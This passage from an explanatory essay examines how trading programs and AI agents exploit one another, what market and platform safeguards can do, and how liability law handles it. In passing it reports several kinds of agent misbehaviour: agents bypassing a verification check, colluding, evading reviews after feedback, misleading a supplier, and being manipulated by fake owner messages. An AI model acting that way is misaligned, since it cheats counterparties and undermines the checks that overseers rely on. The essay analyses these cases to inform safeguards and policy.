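Such a limit could have prevented most of Knight Capital's loss. In 45 minutes, Knight's server built up about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, counting both the shares it bought and those it sold without owning. At a steady pace, that is almost $150 million a minute. A limit of $150 million would have stopped the server after about a minute, even if no one knew about the old Power Peg code. If losses were proportional to the positions, Knight would have lost around $10 million instead of over $460 million.

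But a firm that stops trading can make things worse for everyone else. In 2010, many firms that normally bought shares withdrew because they had hit their risk limits, and Procter & Gamble's price fell further. A limit on one faulty program protects its owner with little effect on the market, but similar limits at many firms can remove most of the buyers at once. A firm can reduce this problem by stopping only the faulty program, or by slowing its orders before blocking them.

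### How an interval auction makes speed less valuable

Halts and order limits act only once something has gone wrong, whereas a frequent batch auction removes one source of profit all the time. In this auction, the exchange collects orders for a short period and then matches them together at a single price.

Suppose a market maker is still offering a share at $10.02 after news has made it worth $10.05. On an ordinary exchange, a bot gains 3 cents if its order arrives 10 microseconds before the market maker's cancellation.

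Now suppose the exchange matches orders every tenth of a second, as Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, proposed. The cancellation still arrives 10 microseconds late, but usually before the next auction, so the bot gets nothing. The bot's speed matters only if the news comes so late that its order makes the auction and the cancellation doesn't. If news can come at any moment, the chance of this is:

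10 microseconds / 100,000 microseconds = 0.01%

At London's rate of 537 races a day in each large stock, a 10-microsecond advantage would matter about once every 19 trading days.

Even then, the bot has to compete on price if another bot is equally fast. On an ordinary exchange, the first bot to accept $10.02 gets the share, but in the auction the highest bidder gets it, so each bot has reason to outbid the other until the price reaches $10.05. The market maker then receives what the share is worth, and neither bot gains. Budish (2023), in *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions*, adds that when the news is a price from the exchange's own last auction, everyone has plenty of time to react, so being slightly faster doesn't help.

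The interval has to be much longer than the difference in speed. *Libra* (2019) calculates how often the slower of two traders wins an opportunity, assuming that each has an equal chance if both make the same auction:

slower trader's chance = ½ × (interval − delay) / interval

| Interval | Chance for a trader who is 1 millisecond slower |
|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 0% |
| 2 milliseconds | 25% |
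| 3 milliseconds | 33% |
| 100 milliseconds | 49.5% |

Some exchanges use a short delay instead. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how IEX, a US exchange, holds all incoming orders for 350 microseconds. The delay mainly protects orders that IEX itself reprices to follow the wider market, since IEX can update them while a sniper's order is waiting. It doesn't change which trader arrives first, because it is the same for everyone.

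### What happened when Taiwan gave up auctions

Until March 2020, the Taiwan Stock Exchange matched orders about every five seconds. It then switched to continuous trading, the opposite of the reform that Budish and colleagues want. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compared 100 large Taiwanese shares with Korean shares before and after the switch. Market makers lost more to better-informed or faster traders, and overall trading costs rose, except in less frequently traded shares, where other costs fell enough to cancel out the increase. Prices became more accurate by some measures and less accurate by others, so the extra sniping brought no clear benefit.

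Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same switch. It used Hong Kong for comparison and found that continuous trading brought lower spreads, more stable prices and more offers to trade. Citadel Securities is a market maker with a stake in the debate. The pandemic began at about the same time as the switch, so the choice of comparison matters a lot. To reduce this problem, Indriawan and colleagues repeated their analysis over several periods, some well away from the start of the pandemic, and got similar results. Neither study tests auctions held every tenth of a second, a fiftieth of the interval Taiwan used.

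Another objection is that traders will leave for exchanges without the safeguard. Traders do respond to differences between venues. In Europe, interval auctions run alongside continuous trading, and they grew after regulators capped trading on venues that hide their orders. But Budish's model suggests that an exchange that switched to auctions alone would gain customers, because investors would get better prices. Others could then copy it, and competition would remove its profits. US exchanges also earn more than $1 billion a year from selling fast connections and data, which would be worth much less under auctions. They may therefore all prefer to keep continuous trading. Exchanges also earn fees on volume, so the increase in trading volume that Indriawan and colleagues found in Taiwan gives them another reason to keep it. Budish thinks a push from regulators might be enough to get one exchange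 to switch.

### Queues and waiting periods for language-model agents

Language-model agents also compete on speed, as they did in Magentic Marketplace, but their response times can differ by seconds instead of microseconds. If one seller's agent usually replies five seconds after another's, a platform that collects offers for a minute would give the slower seller a 46% chance of being picked, by the formula above, even if the buyer picked at random. A buyer that compares the offers could choose better than that.

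A fair queue applies the same idea to shared computers, such as the system that Anthropic's agents flooded with requests. It takes one job from each agent in turn. If the system can run 60 jobs an hour and 30 agents are waiting, each gets two an hour, however many requests it sends. A plain rate limit reduces the flood but still gives agents a reason to send as many requests as the limit allows.

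Fair queues fail if an agent can pretend to be several agents. If one of 30 agents in a queue registers nine extra identities, it gets 10 of every 39 turns, or 26% instead of 3%. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest requiring proof that each account belongs to a different person. Their paper makes proposals for markets of AI agents and contains no experiments.

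One proposal is to let automated overseers freeze an agent or temporarily hold a suspicious transaction, with people reviewing only the hardest cases. A confirmation period would go further and delay every large deal before it becomes binding. The delay might have saved Claude Opus 4.8 from the upsell that cost it over $9,000, but only if a person or a different model had checked the deal. The same agent reviewing the same messages may repeat its mistake.

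Agents can also exploit a free right to cancel. Suppose an agent agrees to buy a part for $100 and has an hour to confirm. If the market price drops to $95, it cancels and buys elsewhere, and if the price rises to $105, it confirms. The seller loses either way, as a market maker does when its offer is out of date. Charging a small cancellation fee or allowing cancellation only for specific errors would reduce this problem.

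### Reputation, shared rules and a variety of models

A reputation system gives agents a reason to keep their promises, provided they can't start again under another name. In the version that Tomašev and colleagues propose, a marketplace signs a digital certificate when an agent completes a deal. Future partners can check the signature, and a regulator could have a dishonest agent's certificates revoked. Agents therefore need lasting identifiers, and an agent with a new one should start with little trust.

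A record of bad behaviour doesn't help an agent that fails to act on it, as Llama's repeated losses in the diner's dilemma show. Reputation also depends on someone noticing the harm, and Project Deal suggests that people may not.

Tomašev and colleagues also propose giving every user the same budget of a special currency, so that richer users can't outbid the rest. They acknowledge that more capable agents may still bid better. In Project Deal, for example, Opus got better prices than Haiku even though everyone had $100. Hiding information might help more. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, would let a buyer's agent prove that it can afford an item without revealing its budget, so a seller couldn't set the price to match.

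Shared rules of conduct have some experimental support. In one test Graber reports, instructions not to collude failed to stop agents, but public rules that the system enforced as the agents acted suppressed collusion. In another experiment Graber cites, pairs of agents bypassed a verification procedure in 94% of runs when it conflicted with their reward. These tests concerned collusion and cheating, but they suggest that a rule against exploiting other agents would also need enforcement. Telling rule-breakers exactly how they were caught may backfire, since Graber describes research agents that evaded the next review more often after getting such feedback.

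Using a variety of models makes it less likely that one trick works on all of them, as the KataGo adversary's poor results against other Go programs suggest. But variety helps less when different models share a habit, such as preferring machine-written text. It also brings together agents with different habits, which is how Llama came to lose to GPT and Claude. A more varied market could therefore have fewer failures that hit every agent at once but more one-sided deals.

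### The cost of making agents harder to exploit

The diner's dilemma also shows why developers can't just train every agent not to cooperate. Llama's habit of ordering the cheap dish lost it points among unfamiliar agents but worked best in a group of Llama agents. If Llama learned to order the expensive dish every time, no other agent could take advantage of it, but each agent in an all-Llama group would lose about a point per round.

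Toughness can also spread to situations where nobody wanted it, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4.7. Advantage Alignment produces a better balance, but not reliably.

An agent should also remain open to correction, meaning that its owner can stop it, overrule it or change its instructions. This can conflict with resistance to manipulation. A seller can easily exploit a buying agent that believes the message "your owner has raised the limit to $200". But an agent that has learned to distrust all such messages may also ignore its real owner, who wants to lower the limit to $50 or cancel the purchase.

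An agent needs to treat its owner's instructions differently from sellers' messages, and the software around it can help. If the owner's instructions arrive through a channel that sellers can't write to, and the payment system enforces the spending limit, the agent doesn't have to judge from the wording whether a message comes from its owner. To check whether training has made the agent too trusting of sellers or too resistant to its owner, developers could measure, before and after, how much it loses to dishonest sellers and how reliably it obeys a genuine order to stop.

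Platforms can also reduce agents' need to be suspicious of each other. If a platform let buyers share signed invoices, for example, the supplier that Claude Opus 5.5 misled about soda prices could ask for one and still offer discounts to honest buyers. On the open internet, where no platform can check such claims, the supplier's agent would have to decide for itself whom to believe.

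## Who is responsible when no one meant it?

When safeguards fail and an agent loses money, its owner may want the money back. In many areas of law, the outcome depends on what somebody intended, knew or agreed to. But if an agent learned by itself to profit from another agent's weakness, it may be that nobody intended, knew about or agreed to what it did.

### Why intent matters

Intent often separates an illegal trade from an ordinary one. US law defines spoofing as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it trades. If two traders send identical orders, only the one who intended to cancel is breaking the law. Traders often cancel orders because prices have moved, and without the intent requirement, regulators could punish them for it.

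| US law | What the accuser has to show | A learned strategy that might escape |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on spoofing | The trader meant to cancel the order | An agent learns that placing and cancelling large orders pays |
| Fraud | Someone knew that a statement was false, or was reckless about it | A bargaining agent invents a competing quote, and its owner never reads the messages |
| Price-fixing | Competitors made an agreement | Two bots separately learn not to undercut each other |

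A company is usually responsible for fraud that its salespeople commit at work, because the law attributes their intent to the company. A program has no intent that the law recognises, so the law has no intent to attribute to the company using it.

Undoing a deal is often easier than punishing someone for it. In many common-law countries, a person can cancel a contract they entered because of an important false statement, even if the speaker believed it. The supplier that Claude Opus 5.5 misled about soda prices might have such a claim if it were a real company. But an agent can also exploit another without saying anything false.

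### Quoine v B2C2

In April 2017, a trading program sold cryptocurrency to two customers of a Singapore exchange at about 250 times the market price. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal traced the sales to a password change.

Quoine ran the exchange and carried out about 98% of the market-making trades on it, using a program that took its prices from other exchanges. On 13 April Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, which then stopped placing new orders. An error message would have revealed the problem, but error messages were turned off.

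The remaining orders dwindled over the next six days. On 19 April the exchange's software wrongly flagged two customers as unable to repay the ether they had borrowed, and bought ether for them at the best price on offer.

That price came from B2C2, another market maker. B2C2's program normally based its prices on the 20 best orders on the exchange. Its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when there were too few orders. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 received 3,093 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. One of the customers had only about 13.5 bitcoin, but the exchange's software spent some 3,000 on its behalf.

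Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, because Quoine's own terms said that a filled order was irreversible.

Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because its customers had made a mistake. A Singapore court can set aside a contract for one side's mistake if the other side knew about it, or should have known and behaved unconscionably. But the programs had traded around midnight, and neither company knew about the trades until later.

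B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, and it could not develop responses of its own. The majority therefore asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he had meant to profit from that. The court found that he had added the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He thought a trade at that price was unlikely, and he didn't know about the fault at the exchange.

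The trial judge had called Boonen's choice opportunistic but not sinister, and four of the five appeal judges let the trades stand. They held that the customers' mistake was about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the trades. But the trial judge had refused to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin, because its price had risen so much by the time of the trial, and left B2C2 to claim damages.

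Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. B2C2 had emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have let Quoine reverse the trades because B2C2 had recognised the error at once and undoing them would have harmed nobody else.

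On the court's findings, the exploitation was unintentional. B2C2 gained from software that would buy at any price, but nobody there had set out to exploit it. Neither program had learned its behaviour.

If B2C2's agent had instead discovered by trial and error that asking 250 times the usual price in an empty market is sometimes profitable, no programmer would have chosen that price. The majority's test would then most favor an owner who knew little about the agent. The majority stated its test only for deterministic programs, and the trial judge expected the law to develop further for AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own". A trained neural network with fixed weights doesn't fit neatly into either category, because nobody chose its outputs, even though it gives the same output for the same input every time when randomness is switched off.

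Owners still can't rely entirely on ignorance. The majority also took into account anything that the programmer, or the person running the program, learned before the trade. An owner who discovers that an agent profits from other people's mistakes, and keeps it running for that reason, could lose the money. This would apply to the laptop seller who checks the sales records in week six. Refusing to look wouldn't help, because Singapore's courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge.

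The result of Mance's test would be the same whether a person wrote the price or an agent learned it. But the test works only for gross errors. Any trader can see that 250 times the market price is wrong, while a 3% premium like Seller K's looks like ordinary business.

### Two day traders and a predictable robot

In a Norwegian case, the people who gained knew what they were doing. Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* names them as Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby. Between November 2007 and March 2008, each separately noticed a pattern in how the broker Timber Hill's robot traded shares.

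The Norwegian Supreme Court's judgment, *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), explains how they used it. The robot raised both its selling and buying prices after every purchase from it, however small, and lowered them after every sale to it.

Suppose the robot sells a share at 10.10 kroner and buys it at 10.00, and moves both prices by 0.05 after each trade. A trader buys 1,000 shares at 10.10, then makes five purchases of 10 shares each. The robot will now buy at 10.30. The trader sells it the 1,000 shares for a gain of 200 kroner, then sells the other 50 at 10.25, their average cost.

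The charges covered 72 such episodes, most lasting only a few minutes. In some, the trader sold first and bought back later. The shares had to be ones few other people traded, or someone else might have interrupted the pattern. Together the two men made about 400,000 kroner before fees.

A court in Oslo convicted them both of market manipulation in 2010, gave them suspended prison sentences and ordered them to give up 270,000 kroner. An appeal court acquitted them in 2011. The Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in May 2012, by three votes to two.

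The judges agreed that the trades fell within the wording of the ban, which covers trades that give misleading signals or create an artificial price. The ban depends on a trade's effect, not its purpose, because lawmakers thought purpose would be too hard to prove. But the wording is so broad that it could cover an investor who splits a large order into small ones to avoid pushing up the price, which is common and legitimate. The majority therefore relied on an unwritten exception for conduct that lawmakers had not meant to punish, and decided, with some doubt, that it protected the two traders.

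In its English summary, the Supreme Court of Norway (2012) wrote that the traders "did not in effect manipulate, but reacted to an inefficiency in the market". The majority added that they were small traders who had acted openly, and that Timber Hill had since stopped adjusting its prices in this way. It also noted that a firm might sensibly choose a cheap, imperfect robot and accept some losses. Making it a crime for other investors to adapt to that robot would be troubling.

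The two dissenting judges replied that the traders had created false prices only to make a profit. A human trader would soon have noticed the losses and stopped, but the robot kept mispricing the shares for months. The effects may also have spread beyond Timber Hill. A manager at the bank DnB NOR contacted the exchange several times, and price swings in one of the shares affected the bank's derivatives.

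A learning agent could find the same trick, which closely resembles the trading loop in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* The traders' plan counted against them, but the agent's owner would have no plan to manipulate anyone. A ban based on effects doesn't require a plan, however, and an agent that ran the trick in hundreds of stocks could do far more damage than two people trading from home. The majority's reasons might then no longer apply.

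Norway's financial regulator, Finanstilsynet, can also fine individuals up to 43 million kroner for market manipulation, whether they acted intentionally or negligently, according to its *Vedtak om overtredelsesgebyr* (a decision imposing a fine).

### Rules that don't depend on intent

Regulators can avoid the question of intent by requiring precautions. Under the US market access rule, in effect since 2011, brokers that trade directly on an exchange must have documented controls against mistaken orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset credit and capital limits (Mondaq). The SEC (2013) brought its first case under the rule against Knight Capital, which agreed to pay $12 million over its runaway orders. The SEC charged Knight with having inadequate safeguards, so it didn't matter that nobody had meant to send the orders.

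The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost. A loss gives the owner of a faulty program a strong reason to fix it, but the owner of an agent that profits from others has no loss to prompt a fix. The market access rule might not stop such an agent either, because its orders may be neither mistaken nor too large.

The European Union has more detailed rules. Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, requires investment firms to test trading algorithms before using them and after any substantial update. The tests must take place away from the live market and check, among other things, that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways. Firms must also be able to cancel all their orders immediately and review their systems every year.

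An agent that keeps learning is hard to fit into these rules, because its behaviour can change without anyone installing an update. The yearly review includes a stress test with twice the highest message traffic of the previous six months. The test checks whether the system can handle heavy traffic, but not whether the agent has learned to exploit a rival.

UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, addresses contracts between automated systems in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), which countries can adopt as their own law. Under the model law, a system's actions normally bind the person who uses it, even if the result is a surprise. But the other party can't rely on an action the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

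Quoine's customers could hardly have expected the exchange's software to pay 250 times the market price on their behalf. It would be harder to decide whether B2C2 should have known this at midnight, when only its program was running, or whether its reaction the next morning is enough. The rule doesn't depend on whether anyone planned to exploit the error, so it could apply equally to a learned strategy. But it would rarely help with small losses, because a buyer could have expected an agent to sometimes pay 3% too much.

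### Laws on pricing algorithms

Competition law generally lets a shop match its rival's prices if it decides to do so independently. US law bans agreements to fix prices, and EU law also bans looser forms of coordination. Calvano and colleagues' bots learned, without communicating, to punish each other for undercutting, so shops that used them might not have agreed to anything.

Recent US state laws focus on competitors that share pricing software. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, defines a "common pricing algorithm" as a method, used by two or more people, that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. It bans using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or while coercing someone to adopt the prices it recommends. The law also makes lawsuits easier to start, because the complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent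 decisions.

A New York law in force since December 2025 bars residential landlords from setting rents on the advice of software that combines data from several landlords, if they know or recklessly disregard what the software does.

Project Nessie would probably not count as a common pricing algorithm under California's AB 325, because only Amazon used it. The FTC's claim about Nessie relies on the agency's power to stop unfair methods of competition, which doesn't require an agreement. Two shops with separately trained bots would probably also fall outside AB 325. If both shops gave competitors' prices to the same language model, the model might fit the definition, but a plaintiff would still have to show a conspiracy or coercion.

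Competition laws are meant to protect customers from high prices, so they do little for a shop whose bot loses to another bot. If a newcomer's bot learns to undercut a rival that is stuck at a high price, it is doing what these laws encourage.

### Proposals for AI agents

A draft bill in the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reported in December that it was still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. Under a rule like this, a wholesaler that lost money to a shop's selling agent might have a claim against the developer of the underlying model, without having to prove that anyone intended the loss. A court would first have to decide whether out-negotiating someone counts as an action against them.

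In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a proposed AI liability directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to prove fault. A separate Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software and doesn't require proof of fault. But it compensates people only for injury, damaged property and lost data, so someone whose agent overpaid would get nothing.

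### Who is in a position to act?

Giving someone legal responsibility achieves little if they can't prevent the loss or repair it. The three tiers in the Australian report by Reid and colleagues help to show who can do either. For exploitation, they work out roughly like this:

| Tier | Who can act | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | That organisation | Retrain either agent, or move the money back |
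| Several organisations follow agreed rules | The platform and each participant | Agree on refunds, suspend an agent, share records |
| Open environments with no central authority | Each organisation for its own agents, and standards bodies and governments for shared systems | Restrict whom an agent deals with and what it can spend, and build ways to identify agents |

Quoine's exchange belonged to the middle tier, and an agreed rule could have settled the dispute. Four weeks before the trades, Quoine posted a risk notice on its website saying it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value". The courts held that the notice was not part of its contract with users, so filled orders remained irreversible under the contract's existing term. A platform that wants the power to undo such trades therefore has to state it clearly in the agreement that every user accepts.

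An organisation can leave the top tier without realising it. Reid and colleagues warn that a company may build a service for human customers and assume that it controls every agent involved. That assumption becomes false once a customer sends their own agent.

They also argue that each agent should have an identifiable party who answers for what it does, as managers answer for their staff. The threat of dismissal or a lawsuit doesn't deter an agent, and an agent's identity may be short-lived. In some cases, though, harmful behaviour emerges from several agents together and no single one is at fault. Their report identifies who can act but doesn't settle who should be liable.

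### Deployers, developers or platforms?

The company or person who deploys an agent sets its goal, keeps its profits and can switch it off. If the laptop shop's agent takes $1,000 from the wholesaler's bot, the shop has the money and could return it. The main objection to holding deployers liable is that many of them, such as a family with a shopping agent, can't foresee or even detect what their agents have learned.

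This objection is stronger against fines than against refunds, since a refund only takes away a gain the owner didn't plan to make. But refunds alone deter little. If each case brings in $1,000 and victims notice one in ten, an owner who refunds the noticed cases still keeps an average of $900 per case. Removing the profit entirely would take a payment of $10,000 for each noticed case, which would be harsh on an owner who couldn't have known. It would make more sense to order refunds when the error and the gain are clear, and to reserve larger penalties for owners who knew or were careless.

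In some places, even refunds would require a change in the law. Quoine also argued that B2C2 had been unjustly enriched, but the Singapore Court of Appeal rejected that argument because the contracts were valid.

Developers can correct a model's habits in every copy at once. Anthropic, for example, could remove the training that had contributed to Claude Opus 4.7's dishonesty, which no deployer could have done. The main objection to developer liability is that developers don't control how others use their models. In the vending-machine tests, for instance, the instruction to "do whatever it takes" came from the testers.

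Making developers liable only for harm to third parties could also lead them to overcorrect, leaving their own customers with agents as easy to exploit as Opus 4.8. When both agents run on the same model, one company produced both the exploit and the weakness.

Platforms can see both sides of a deal, delay it and sometimes reverse it. They are also the obvious party to pay when their own fault causes the loss, as Quoine's did. But a platform liable for every unfair deal would have to decide which prices are fair, and might exclude small or unfamiliar agents to protect itself. Agents dealing with each other on the open internet may also have no platform between them.

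Shifting losses away from the owner of the weaker agent has a drawback too, because the owner then has less reason to fix the agent, whoever pays instead. In both court cases the loss stayed with the side whose software had gone wrong, and Timber Hill changed its robot. It would have had less reason to do so if a court had returned its money each time. This argument is much weaker for people whose agents run on a model they can't inspect or change.
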